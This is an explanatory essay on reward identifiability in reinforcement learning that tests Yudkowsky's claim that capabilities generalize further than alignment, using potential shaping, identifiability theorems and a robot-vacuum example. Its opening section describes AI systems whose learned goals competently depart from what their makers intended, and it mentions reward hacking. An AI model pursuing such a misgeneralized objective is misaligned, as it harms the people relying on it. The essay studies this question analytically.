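# Why rewards can stay ambiguous when dynamics do not, even with equal training data

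## The claim and the comparison that would test it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state at each moment includes the robot's position, its battery level, how full its dust bin is, and where the crumbs are. The agent chooses an action, such as driving forward, turning, or emptying the bin at the dock. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, for each state and action. For example, driving forward on a wooden floor moves the robot twenty centimetres and drains a little charge. The reward function is the rule that gives a number for each step, such as one point for every crumb the robot picks up. The return is the sum of those numbers over one cleaning run, or episode. Many systems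 discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes *t* steps into the run by γ^*t*, with γ between 0 and 1, so that a crumb now counts for more than a crumb in ten minutes. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return.

Some agents learn a policy directly, but a model-based agent first learns a model of the dynamics (often called a world model) and a model of the reward function (a reward model). *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that both are ordinary prediction problems. Given a fixed record of experience, learning the reward function means predicting a number, and learning the dynamics means predicting a probability distribution over next states. The agent can then practise on runs generated by the world model, adjusting its policy to raise the scores the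 reward model gives each step. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent of this kind called Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play of the video game Minecraft and practised only inside its world model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without playing it during training, though it did so in just 0.7% of hour-long test episodes.

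The reward model and the dynamics model can fail separately. A robot with a good reward model will still bump into the furniture if its dynamics model is bad. The failure that worries people who work on AI safety is a bad reward model combined with good dynamics, because the robot then competently cleans the wrong thing.

### Yudkowsky's point 21 and Soares's free parameter

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the second failure is the one to expect. His argument is point 21 in a 2022 list of reasons for thinking that advanced AI will be lethal, which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He reasons that there is roughly one right answer to the question of what the environment is like, and that a learner with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, which training then corrects. In his phrase, "reality hits back". He sees no comparable correction for goals.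 The choice of a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes, as a reward function scores steps) leaves "unbounded degrees of freedom", and training does not correct a goal that fits the training signal on the cases tried but departs from it on a wider range. He concludes that capabilities generalize further than alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. His example is human evolution, in which natural selection optimized our ancestors only for reproductive fitness. Their descendants became able to land on the Moon, but their motives did not stay fixed on fitness.

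Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, made the same claim central to an essay that year. He wrote that good capabilities form something like an "attractor well". Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, so learners converge on those lessons from many starting points. What the system optimizes for is a "free parameter" of the well, and nothing pulls it as strongly towards the objective its makers intended.

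Both men are concerned with systems far more capable than a vacuum cleaner, and with goals that form inside a trained system, which need not resemble any reward model. Yudkowsky treats that last difficulty separately in point 16, where he argues that training hard on an exact objective does not by itself produce that objective inside the system. But experiments with small agents can test the core claim of point 21, that data determine the dynamics but leave the objective ambiguous.

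### Why the obvious comparison is unfair

Suppose the robot moves to a new flat, where its world model still predicts well but its reward model does not. This would not yet show that Yudkowsky is right, because the robot had much less training data for rewards than for dynamics. Every second of every run produced a new example of the dynamics, made up of a state, an action and the next state, which was a whole vector of sensor readings. For the reward, the owner pressed a button once, at the end of the run. An hour's cleaning therefore gave 3,600 vectors and one score. Almost any learner would do worse on the score because it had so few examples, rather than because of anything peculiar to rewards.

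Dreamer 4 shows this imbalance in a working system. Its recordings run at 20 frames per second, which makes about 183 million frames, each a possible target for the dynamics. Its reward labels are sparse yes-or-no marks for 20 tasks, and a practised human player needs some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to earn the mark for a diamond. Hafner and colleagues trained the dynamics on sequences drawn uniformly from the recordings, but for rewards and behaviour they added an equal share of sequences in which the player accomplished a task, to strengthen the signal. The training data for dynamics and rewards therefore differ in coverage (which states and actions appear) as well as in the density of targets.

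Two experiments on Dreamer 4's predecessors suggest that thin supervision can do a lot of harm even without ambiguity. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamerV2's training objective adds up an error for every pixel and colour channel of the predicted image but only a single error for the reward, which made the reward term about a hundred times smaller. Multiplying that term by 10 or 100 let the agent learn simulated robot-arm tasks from considerably less experience. *HarmonyDream* then held the data fixed, using one stored set of attempts at pulling up a lever. At the default weight, the model tied the lever's movement to the arm's and predicted both the transitions and the rewards wrongly. At a weight of 100 it predicted both correctly, so the stored data had contained enough information to learn them.

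*DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward model missed most sparse rewards, even in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with no randomness and nothing hidden from the agent. The paper's explanation assumes a reward of size *R* at a single step and a squared-error training penalty. A model that always predicts zero then has a penalty of *R*², while one that predicts the reward a step early has a penalty of 2*R*², half for the false alarm and half for the miss. Unless a model can predict the exact step, it does better to ignore the reward. *DreamSmooth* also tested whether scarcity was to blame, by drawing a rewarded sequence half the time in a robot-arm task. This helped, but less than spreading each reward over the neighbouring steps did, so the problem came partly from scarcity and partly from confining each reward to a single step. In a game like Crafter,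 neither cause involves two reward functions that fit the data equally well.

Rewards can also be easier to learn than dynamics. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the reward function as usually the easier of the two, since it adds only one number to the prediction. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured the difference in an artificial control task whose true dynamics and reward function were small random neural networks. They trained networks of the same design on varying numbers of examples, where each example gave either the next state or the reward for a single state and action. Reward error fell roughly as *N*^−0.96 with the number of examples *N*, and dynamics error as *N*^−0.11. Ten times the data therefore cut reward error by a factor of about 9 and dynamics error by a factor of about 1.3. This gap is consistent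 with a reward being one number and a next state being many, but its size depends on the networks and dimensions they chose, and they did not test on unfamiliar situations. Still, the result counts against using a raw comparison of the two errors to support point 21, because rewards were easier to learn than dynamics when every step had a label.

### Three grades of equal data

A fair comparison has to specify what it holds equal. There are three grades, each of which adds a condition to the one before:

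1. Equal coverage: the same states and actions appear in the training data for the dynamics and for the reward function.
2. Equal label count: every step that has a next-state label also has a reward label of its own, in place of one total for the episode.
3. Equal information: each reward label narrows down the reward function as much as each next-state label narrows down the dynamics.

It is easy to produce as many reward labels as dynamics labels, but the extra labels may add no information. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes a robot-learning system in which a separate reward head turns sparse task success into a progress score for each step. These scores are useful for training a policy, but they derive from the same record of successes and failures, so going from one label per attempt to one per step adds no evidence about what earns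 reward.

Equal information is harder to establish, because counting bits is not enough. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of language-model training by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that supervised training supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens (word fragments) in an episode, while the usual kind of reinforcement learning supplies about one bit per episode. With episodes of thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning therefore supplies roughly a thousand times less information per token. One of the company's runs, on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, had some 320,000 bits to learn from. Yet reinforcement learning can improve a language model within a few dozen steps. A blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), suggests an explanation its author calls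 speculative, which is that most of the bits in text prediction concern details irrelevant to the task, whereas the single bit of success or failure concerns the task itself.

Likewise, a robot's camera frame full of flickering leaves holds many bits, but few of them are about the dynamics. The comparison has to equalize how much the data reduce uncertainty about the function to be learned, whatever the size of the label. An experimenter can approximate this by training the world model to predict only one quantity, such as the battery level, and comparing it with a model that predicts the reward, which is also a single number.

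The argument from non-identifiability is that many reward functions fit the training data, however much of it there is. For example, one reward function for a robot vacuum cleaner might give a point for each crumb when the robot picks it up, while another gives all the points when the robot empties its bin at the dock. If every run ends with an empty bin and rewards are not discounted, both functions give the same return on every run, so even a million returns can't distinguish them. A theorem in the next section makes this general. The second-by-second log of transitions does not seem to leave the same ambiguity about the dynamics.

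But this comparison uses totals for the rewards and individual steps for the dynamics. Suppose the log recorded only the total charge the robot used on each run. Every run includes one departure from the dock and one arrival, so the totals could never show how much charge each uses. The dynamics would then be ambiguous for the same reason as the rewards. Conversely, a reward label at every step would distinguish the two reward functions at the first crumb.

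Unlimited data remove differences in the amount of data but not in the kind. Equal coverage is enough if non-identifiability is meant to explain why existing agents mislearn rewards, because many of them learn from totals and overall judgements. Showing an asymmetry that would remain however people labelled the data requires equal information. An equal number of labels is not quite enough, because a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at every step might show only whether each reward was positive, leaving its size unknown however much data was collected.

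### Inside the covered region and outside it

Economists have long distinguished two ways data can fall short. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans. Statistical inference problems come from finite samples and shrink as observations accumulate. Identification problems would remain even if we knew the exact probability distribution behind the observations, and only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can relieve them. *A general theory of identification* (2020) describes inference as how to learn from data and identification as what there is to learn from them.

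*Position* (2026) includes a short proof that more data does not help when two hypotheses produce exactly the same distribution of data but give different answers to some question. Any estimation method returns each answer with the same probability under both, so its chances of being right under the two hypotheses add up to at most one. It is therefore wrong at least half the time under at least one of them, at every sample size.

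How much an agent must assume to predict outcomes in a new place depends on whether its data can include that place. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes prediction at points where data can occur from prediction at points where they cannot. Where data can occur, very weak assumptions suffice, because one can average the outcomes of nearby observations and narrow the neighbourhood as the sample grows. Elsewhere, the data alone determine nothing. Assuming that the function is continuous does not help, because continuity means that outcomes are similar at close enough points but does not specify how close is enough. Prediction there requires an assumption about the shape of the whole function, such as that it is a straight line, and no test on the existing data can detect whether that assumption fails there.

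So there are two questions about the robot. The first is what unlimited data of a given kind determine about the states and actions they cover. The second is how the learner extends its answer to the states and actions they don't cover. Dynamics have no advantage over rewards in principle on the second question. If the old flat had only wooden floors, two versions of the dynamics that agree on wood but differ on carpet fit the record equally well. The same is true of two reward functions that agree about crumbs but differ about a dropped earring. The robot's predictions on carpet depend on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some of the fitting functions over others.

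Learned dynamics do fail in this way. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested several families of world models on situations where each state factor and each action was familiar but the combination was rare in training, and found consistent failures. Dreamer 4 did better on a different test. Hafner and colleagues trained it on videos of all three Minecraft dimensions but gave it the players' actions for only one. In the other two, its scores on two measures of image similarity were 76% and 80% of those of a model given all the actions. When they also left out the videos of the other two dimensions, its predictions for one of those dimensions were poor.

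Point 21 conflates what data determine with how learners generalize beyond the data. The "unbounded degrees of freedom" concern the first, and the conclusion that capabilities generalize further concerns the second, so the argument needs another premise. Reward functions that stay ambiguous may still recommend the same behaviour everywhere, as the pick-up and emptying versions do if the robot always empties its bin. A dynamics model that the data fully determine in one flat may still predict wrongly when the robot reaches its first carpet. Yudkowsky offers a candidate for the missing premise in point 22, where he holds that general intelligence has a simple core structure and alignment has none. Soares's attractor well is a similar candidate. Both are claims about inductive bias, so no proof about what data determine can establish them.

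"Reality hits back" is a separate argument about what happens once the robot is on the carpet. When the robot moves slowly over the first metre, it gets a new dynamics label without anyone having to supply it, but nothing in the room provides a reward label for the earring. As the robot explores, coverage therefore grows for its dynamics and not for its reward function. This may well be the strongest part of point 21. However, it depends on dynamics getting more supervision than reward, and a comparison with equal data removes that difference by design, so it can neither confirm nor refute the argument.

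## Proofs about rewards: what complete data on returns leaves open

One formula turns the reward function that pays the robot vacuum cleaner for each crumb at pick-up into the one that pays for the whole load at the dock. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, while looking for changes to a reward function that leave the best policy as it was. They called it potential shaping. Each state *s* gets a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and every step earns the change in potential on top of its old reward:

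R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the next state. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the number of crumbs in the robot's bin, picking up a crumb lowers the potential by one, which cancels the point for the crumb. Emptying a bin of twelve crumbs raises the potential by twelve, so the robot gets all twelve points at the dock.

The return stays the same because the extra payments cancel. Over three steps through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, with γ = 1, they add up to

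[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the potentials at the two ends remain. If Φ is zero at both ends, the return does not change. This holds for the robot, which starts and finishes with an empty bin.

The terms still cancel under discounting. The reward added at step *t* is multiplied by γ^*t*, so its γΦ(*s*′) term becomes γ^(*t*+1)Φ(*s*′). This cancels the −Φ(*s*) term of the next step, which is also multiplied by γ^(*t*+1). After *n* steps the return has changed by γ^*n*Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀). In an episode that never ends, the first term approaches zero as long as γ is below 1.

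### Five rewards and three returns

A world with three states is enough to show everything that returns leave open. Every episode starts in A, where the agent can go left to B or right to C. From B it can exit, which ends the episode, or cross to C. From C it can only exit. The discount factor γ is 1, and the potentials are Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = −1, with zero for A and for the end state.

| Step | True reward | Change in potential | Shaped reward |
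|---|---|---|---|
| A, left, to B | 1 | +3 | 4 |
| A, right, to C | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B, out | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| B, across, to C | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| C, out | 2 | +1 | 3 |

There are only three possible episodes, and each has the same return under both reward functions. Going left and then out returns 1 + 4 = 5 under the true rewards and 4 + 1 = 5 under the shaped ones. Going right and then out returns 2 + 2 = 4 under the true rewards and 1 + 3 = 4 under the shaped ones. Going left, across and then out returns 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 under the true rewards and 4 − 4 + 3 = 3 under the shaped ones. Data on returns therefore can't distinguish the two functions, even though they differ on the reward for every step and on whether going left has a higher reward than leaving from B.

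Someone who knows only the returns has three equations in five unknown rewards, which leaves two free numbers, Φ(B) and Φ(C), that can take any values. The dynamics don't have to be solved for, because the same three episodes contain all five transitions and the log records each one directly. For example, it records that left leads from A to B and across leads from B to C.

A learning algorithm still has to output one set of rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat each return as a sum of rewards weighted by how often the agent visited each state and action, and estimate the rewards by least squares with a penalty on large values. With unlimited data from the small world above, this method would converge to rewards of 2.125, 2.375, 2.875, −0.75 and 1.625, in the order of the table. These reproduce all three returns exactly, but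 all five rewards are wrong. The returns give only three equations for five unknown rewards, so the penalty, an inductive bias towards small values, determines which of the many solutions the method outputs.

### What Theorem 3.7 leaves free

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that the exact returns of all possible episodes determine the reward function up to zero-initial potential shaping and arbitrary values on unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.7).

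"Zero-initial" means that the potential is zero in every state where an episode can start. The paper's definition of potential shaping also sets it to zero in states that end an episode. An unreachable transition is one that no episode can contain. If the little world had a state D with a door into B, but no way for the agent to get into D, the reward for using that door could be a million without affecting any return. "Up to" means that every change of these two kinds preserves all the returns, and that any change that preserves all the returns is a combination of them. The paper's setting has endless episodes and γ below 1, but the argument also holds for γ = 1 when every episode ends.

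Cancelling terms proves the first direction. For the second, suppose that two reward functions give every episode the same return, and pick a state that episodes can reach, such as B. If the new reward function adds some amount on the way into B, it must subtract the same amount on the way out, because the returns are equal. The agent can combine any way in with any way out, so the amount must be the same for all of them. It therefore depends only on B, which makes it a potential. In the example, the two ways of finishing from B are truly worth 4 and 2, but 1 and −1 under the shaped rewards, which is 3 less in both cases. The two ways of getting to C are truly worth 2 and 1, but 1 and 0 under the shaped rewards, which is 1 less in both cases. With discounting, one divides the amount by γ^*n* for a way in that takes *n* steps, and the rest of the argument is the same.

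So there is one free number for every reachable state, except the states where episodes start or end. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the matching count for unrestricted potentials, which form a space with one dimension per state. The total can be large, but it is definite. In a large deterministic world with ten actions in each state, each state has ten unknown rewards and one free number, so complete returns determine about nine-tenths of what there is to know. Yudkowsky's "unbounded degrees of freedom" therefore overstates what returns leave open about reachable states. Each free number can take any value, but the free numbers can combine only as the formula allows.

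More episodes do not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner has seen all of them. Repeating the run of left and out gives the same equation, or at most a better estimate of the 5 if the rewards are noisy. A world with loops has infinitely many different episodes, but the potentials cancel in each. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) found a related pattern in simulations with limited feedback. Across 200 sampled layouts, how far the reward could be identified depended on the layout rather than on the amount of feedback. Corrections and emergency stops, which compare only behaviour from the same starting state, still left a comparatively wide range of reward functions possible after 20 pieces of feedback.

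An assumption about the reward function can remove ambiguity that more episodes cannot. Skalse and colleagues note that narrower classes of reward function leave less ambiguity, though the narrowing may not be warranted. If the learner assumes that the reward depends only on the state the agent is leaving, the example has three equations in three unknowns and exactly one solution: 6 for leaving A, −1 for leaving B and −2 for leaving C. This solution fits every return perfectly, but it is wrong, since the true rewards for the two ways of leaving B are 4 and 0. Further episodes would not reveal the mistake, because the solution is the true reward function shaped with Φ(B) = 5 and Φ(C) = 4.

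Engineers sometimes deliberately use the fact that different divisions of reward within an episode can give the same return. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tasks in which the reward comes long after the actions that earned it, spreads an episode's return over its steps while preserving the total. Whether a learner that picks a wrong division also behaves wrongly depends on whether the agent stays in the same environment.

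### Comparisons instead of scores

People find it hard to score a whole episode, so many systems show them two episodes and ask which is better. These comparisons reveal everything that exact returns do except one number, provided that the raters make mistakes in a particular way.

The usual model makes the probability of preferring one episode over another depend on the difference between their returns:

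P(second preferred) = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

*G*₁ and *G*₂ are the two returns, and β measures how reliable the rater is. With β = 1, a rater prefers the episode worth 5 to the one worth 4 about 73% of the time, and to the one worth 3 about 88% of the time. Unlimited data reveal these percentages exactly, and anyone who knows β can convert them back into differences of 1 and 2. But the data cannot show whether the best episode is worth 5 or 105. Theorem 3.9 therefore allows the potential at the start to be any constant *k*, as long as it is the same for every starting state. The example now has two equations and three free numbers. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that this extra freedom does not harm the choice of policy, because it shifts every return by the same amount.

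Under Theorem 3.8, noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of episodes determine the reward of every possible transition, so the ambiguity disappears. The proof needs only comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, which has no steps and therefore a return of zero. The log of the odds that a rater prefers the step, divided by β, is then the step's reward. A rater with β = 1 would prefer leaving from B to the empty fragment 98% of the time if the reward is 4, and 73% of the time if it is 1.

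Few people have been asked to compare a robot's step with an empty fragment, but that comparison matters. If raters compare only single steps with one another, their answers fix the differences between the five rewards but allow a constant to be added to all of them. Adding 3 to each reward in the example raises the returns of the two-step episodes by 6 and the return of the three-step episode by 9. The returns go from 5, 4 and 3 to 11, 10 and 12, so the worst episode becomes the best. Single-step comparisons leave one free number where whole-episode comparisons left three, but that one number disrupts the ranking of episodes more.

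| Unlimited data of this kind | Independent equations | Free numbers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | 2 | 3 |
| Exact returns of whole episodes | 3 | 2 |
| Noisy comparisons of one step with another | 4 | 1 |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, including empty ones | 5 | 0 |
| Exact returns from every state | 5 | 0 |
| A reward label on every step | 5 | 0 |

The results on comparisons depend heavily on the model of the rater. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal less, because the data would show only that 5 beats 4 and 4 beats 3, not by how much. The model may also be wrong to assume that raters compare sums of rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that people's choices between clips follow regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available, more closely than the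 sum of rewards. Potential shaping does not affect regret. Going across from B yields 2 less than going out under both the true rewards (2 against 4) and the shaped ones (−1 against 1). If people judge fragments this way, comparing fragments will not remove the potentials, and the result of Theorem 3.8 does not apply to those comparisons. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise treats identifiability as depending partly on the assumed model of how the rater decides.

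### What per-step labels remove

Labeling the reward on every step removes the ambiguity, since the labels supply all five unknown rewards. Some pairs of labels are also enough. Once the learner knows that the reward is 1 for left and 2 for right, it can work out from the returns that the reward is 4 for leaving from B, 2 for leaving from C, and 0 for going across. Labels on left and on leaving from B would not be enough, because the learner already knows that those two rewards add up to 5.

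Returns can also rule out the shaped rewards if episodes start in more states. If an episode starts in C and the agent goes out, the return is 2 under the true rewards but 3 under the shaped ones. If it starts in B and the agent goes out, the return is 4 under the true rewards but 1 under the shaped ones. These two observations fix Φ(C) and Φ(B) at zero. In the terms of Theorem 3.7, when every state is a starting state, a zero-initial potential is zero everywhere, so shaping can no longer change the rewards.

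The ambiguity comes from summing rewards between fixed endpoints. Totals for whole runs leave every potential free, however many runs there are. Suppose instead that the robot's owner cuts each run at a random moment and reports two totals, one for each part. The first total covers the steps from the start to the robot's state at the cut, so it fixes that state's potential at zero. Given enough runs, the cuts fall in every reachable state and the data determine every reachable reward. This takes only two labels per run, however long the run is.

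### Do totals count as equally dense data?

An episode of *H* steps yields *H* transitions and one total reward, so by simple counting the training data for dynamics and rewards are not equal. But the random cuts show that this count is a poor guide to what a learner can find out about the reward function. Research on how many episodes a learner needs also shows that totals are surprisingly good data for finding a policy.

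Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, for a learner with a fixed set of recorded episodes, total rewards are no harder to learn from than per-step rewards, up to factors that grow as a power of the episode length. The proof assumes that the recordings cover the relevant states and actions. Errors in the per-step rewards can cancel within an episode, as they do for the shaped rewards in the example, and the proof handles them much as Skalse and colleagues handle potentials. If the errors nearly cancel over whole episodes, then at any state that the recordings visit often, the total error before that state can't vary much from one episode to another, and neither can the total error after it. The errors therefore also nearly cancel in new episodes pieced together from familiar steps, so the learner can predict a policy's total reward without knowing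 the reward at each step.

Ren and Xie found that a learner given one total reward per episode needs on the order of *H*⁴/ε² episodes in the worst case to get within ε of the best policy's return. The known lower bound for per-step labels is on the order of *H*³/ε² episodes. Learning from totals can therefore take up to a factor of *H* more episodes, even in a deterministic chain where there is nothing to learn about the dynamics. But each episode with per-step labels has *H* labels instead of one, so both figures come to the order of *H*⁴/ε² labels, and totals are no worse per label at this task.

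Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied the cases between one label per episode and one per step. The learner chooses its own episodes and gets one label for each of *m* equal segments. When the labels were sums, using more segments hardly reduced the total shortfall from the best policy. More segments give more labels, but each label covers fewer steps and gives less information about the whole episode, and the two effects cancel out. In their experiment, with 100-step episodes and between 1 and 100 segments, the shortfall stayed almost level, falling slightly when the segments were shortest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended the finding to environments with too many states to list, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

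For known dynamics, Du and colleagues assume that some mixture of policies makes a certain matrix of visit counts invertible, which amounts to assuming that the labels could in principle determine every reward. The A, B, C world fails this condition when the labels are whole-episode totals, because three kinds of episode cannot determine five numbers. Du and colleagues' bound for known dynamics therefore cannot be used to argue that totals are as informative about rewards as per-step labels.

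Feedback on whole segments also works less well when the label is cruder than a sum. If each segment gets only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the bound of Du and colleagues contains the factor exp(*Hr*/2*m*), where *r* is the largest possible reward per step and *m* is the number of segments. With *H* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, as in their settings, this factor is about 3.5 for 20 segments and about 70 billion for one. The total for a long segment can be so high or so low that the label is almost always the same, whatever the agent does. Ren and Xie found a similar problem when an episode counts as a success only if every step succeeds. A learner may then need on the order of 2^*H* recorded episodes, because nearly all of them are failures that do not show which step went wrong. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when the learner must explore for itself, feedback on outcomes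 alone is fundamentally worse than per-step feedback on some problems.

Step-by-step mathematics is closer to this all-or-nothing case than to a sum, which may be why finer labels helped there. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) trained reward models to pick out good solutions to mathematics problems. One large reward model labelled either each step or the whole solution, so the labels came from the same source in both conditions. The training sets had between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and at every size the models trained on step labels were better at choosing among 500 candidate solutions. But labelling each step also produces more labels per solution, so the experiment can't show whether whole-solution labels did worse because they were more ambiguous or because there were fewer of them.

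Totals can therefore count as equally dense data if the aim is a good policy in the world that produced them, but not if the aim is to know the reward function. Theorem 3.7 shows that an agent trained on totals can get its rewards wrong even with no shortage of data. The theorem does not establish that any asymmetry between rewards and dynamics remains when every step has an exact reward label.

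## Proofs about dynamics: what complete data on transitions leaves open

Exact returns leave one number in the reward function undetermined for nearly every state, however many episodes the learner sees. We can study dynamics the same way, by assuming unlimited data of some kind and asking how many versions of the dynamics still fit.

Dynamics are easiest to learn when the learner observes the whole state. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner tries to climb from the hall floor onto a rug, with a 0.9 probability of success, and otherwise slips back. After 100 attempts, the fraction of successes is typically within about 0.03 of the true probability, and after 10,000 attempts within about 0.003. With unlimited attempts, the fraction converges to 0.9 and no other value fits. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) considers a learner that can request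 a sample of the next state for any state and action. It proves that, in the worst case, no method needs substantially fewer samples than the obvious one, which is to use the observed fractions as the model and plan with them.

Unlike that learner, a robot with a fixed log cannot ask about every state and action. If the log contains no attempt to climb the bedroom rug, it is consistent with any probability of success from 0 to 1.

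The same is true of a reward function when every step has its own label. At each state and action in the log, the learner averages the labels, and the average converges to the expected reward. If the labels are noiseless, one is enough. In a world with 100 states, the learner must learn 99 transition probabilities for each state and action (the hundredth follows, because they add up to one) but only one expected reward. There is therefore more to learn about the dynamics, but unlimited data determine both functions, though only at the states and actions in the log, so no asymmetry remains when states are fully observed and per-step labels are exact.

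### Do transitions constrain one another?

A defender of point 21 might object that this treats each transition as an isolated fact. All the robot's observations come from one world, so what it learns in the hall ought to narrow down what could happen in the bedroom, whereas learning one reward doesn't seem to narrow down another. The objection could mean that predictions must be consistent over time, or that the same law holds everywhere.

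Consistency over time is a matter of multiplication. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the probability of a whole episode as the probability of its starting state times, for every step, the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the next state follows:

P(episode) = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

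Here π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*. If the robot climbs one rug with probability 0.9 and the next with probability 0.8, it must climb both with probability 0.72. A model that predicted 0.5 for the pair would contradict its own single-step predictions. This constrains long-run predictions, but it adds no information once the learner has seen the single steps, because the 0.72 already follows from them. It also doesn't help the learner infer the dynamics in the bedroom. Rewards obey the same kind of constraint, since an episode's return must equal the sum of its rewards.

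Assuming that one law holds everywhere is more powerful, because the law also covers places the robot has never been. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Linearly-Parameterized MDPs with a Generative Model* (2021) makes this assumption precise. It describes each pair of state and action by a short list of features and assumes that the transition probabilities depend linearly on those features. Samples at as many "anchor" pairs as there are features then give the transition probabilities at every other pair. With ten features, ten anchor pairs are enough, even in a world with a million states.

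This result depends on the assumption, though, and one can make the same assumption about rewards. Suppose two features describe each of the robot's steps, the metres it drives and the grams of dust it picks up. Both the charge it uses (part of the dynamics) and the reward could then be weighted sums of these features.

| Step | Metres | Grams of dust | Charge used | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
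| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Hall | 1 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| Bedroom, never visited | 2 | 5 | 16 | 18 |

The hall step has two more grams of dust than the kitchen step. It uses four more units of charge and earns eight more points, so each gram uses 2 units and earns 4 points. Subtracting the kitchen step's one gram leaves 3 units of charge and −1 point for its metre. The bedroom step, with two metres and five grams, must therefore use 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16 units and earn −1 × 2 + 4 × 5 = 18 points, although the robot has never been there. The kitchen and hall rewards constrain the bedroom reward as tightly as the battery readings from those rooms constrain the bedroom battery reading.

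The two predictions also fail under the same conditions. If the hall step had covered two metres and two grams, it would have been double the kitchen step, and the learner could not have separated the effect of a metre from the effect of a gram in either column. Both predictions would also be wrong if the straight line did not continue beyond the steps in the log.

The linear assumption even removes most of the ambiguity that returns leave. If one run covers 10 metres and 20 grams and returns 70 points, while another covers 10 metres and 30 grams and returns 110, the extra ten grams are worth 40 points, and the two weights follow as before without per-step labels. Returns cannot determine the weight of a feature whose total is the same on every run, such as the change in battery level when every run starts and ends with a full battery. That weight never affects an undiscounted return, so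 this is another case of potential shaping, limited to one feature.

The claim that physical transitions in one place constrain those in another is about which functions the learner considers possible. It may still favour dynamics. Batteries obey the same physics in every room, whereas an owner who wants crumbs off the kitchen floor may not want the seed out of the budgie's cage. If wishes depend on context in more ways than physics does, a learner that assumes one simple rule will be wrong about rewards more often. But this advantage for dynamics comes from the learner's inductive bias, not from what the data determine. A learner may also fail to find a universal law even when one exists. Some neural networks have learned to predict orbits without learning the law of gravitation.

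### Dynamics from summaries

A summary of the transitions can leave the dynamics ambiguous, just as totals leave rewards ambiguous. Suppose the robot's log records its position every two seconds, and every entry shows it in the room where it started, whether it starts in the kitchen or the hall. The robot may be staying where it is, or it may be changing rooms every second and returning before the next entry. No amount of logging at that interval can distinguish the two.

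A less contrived summary is the one that planning algorithms use. A planner does not need to know where an action leads, only how good the destinations are on average. It works out the value of a state by a Bellman update, which adds the expected immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next states:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

The function *v* gives the planner's current value for each state, and E averages over the actions that the policy π chooses and the next states that follow. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they produce the same update for every policy and every function in those sets.

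Very different dynamics can pass this test. Suppose that driving forward from the doorway could take the robot to the sofa, the table or the shelf, which the planner values at 0, 5 and 10. The robot actually always reaches the table, so the average value is 5. A model that sends it to the sofa half the time and the shelf half the time also gives 5, although it never predicts the right place. Any blend of the two gives 5 as well, so the probability of reaching the table remains undetermined. A second value function, with 1 for the table and 0 for the other places, would determine it, because the average would be 1 under the true dynamics and 0 under the wrong model.

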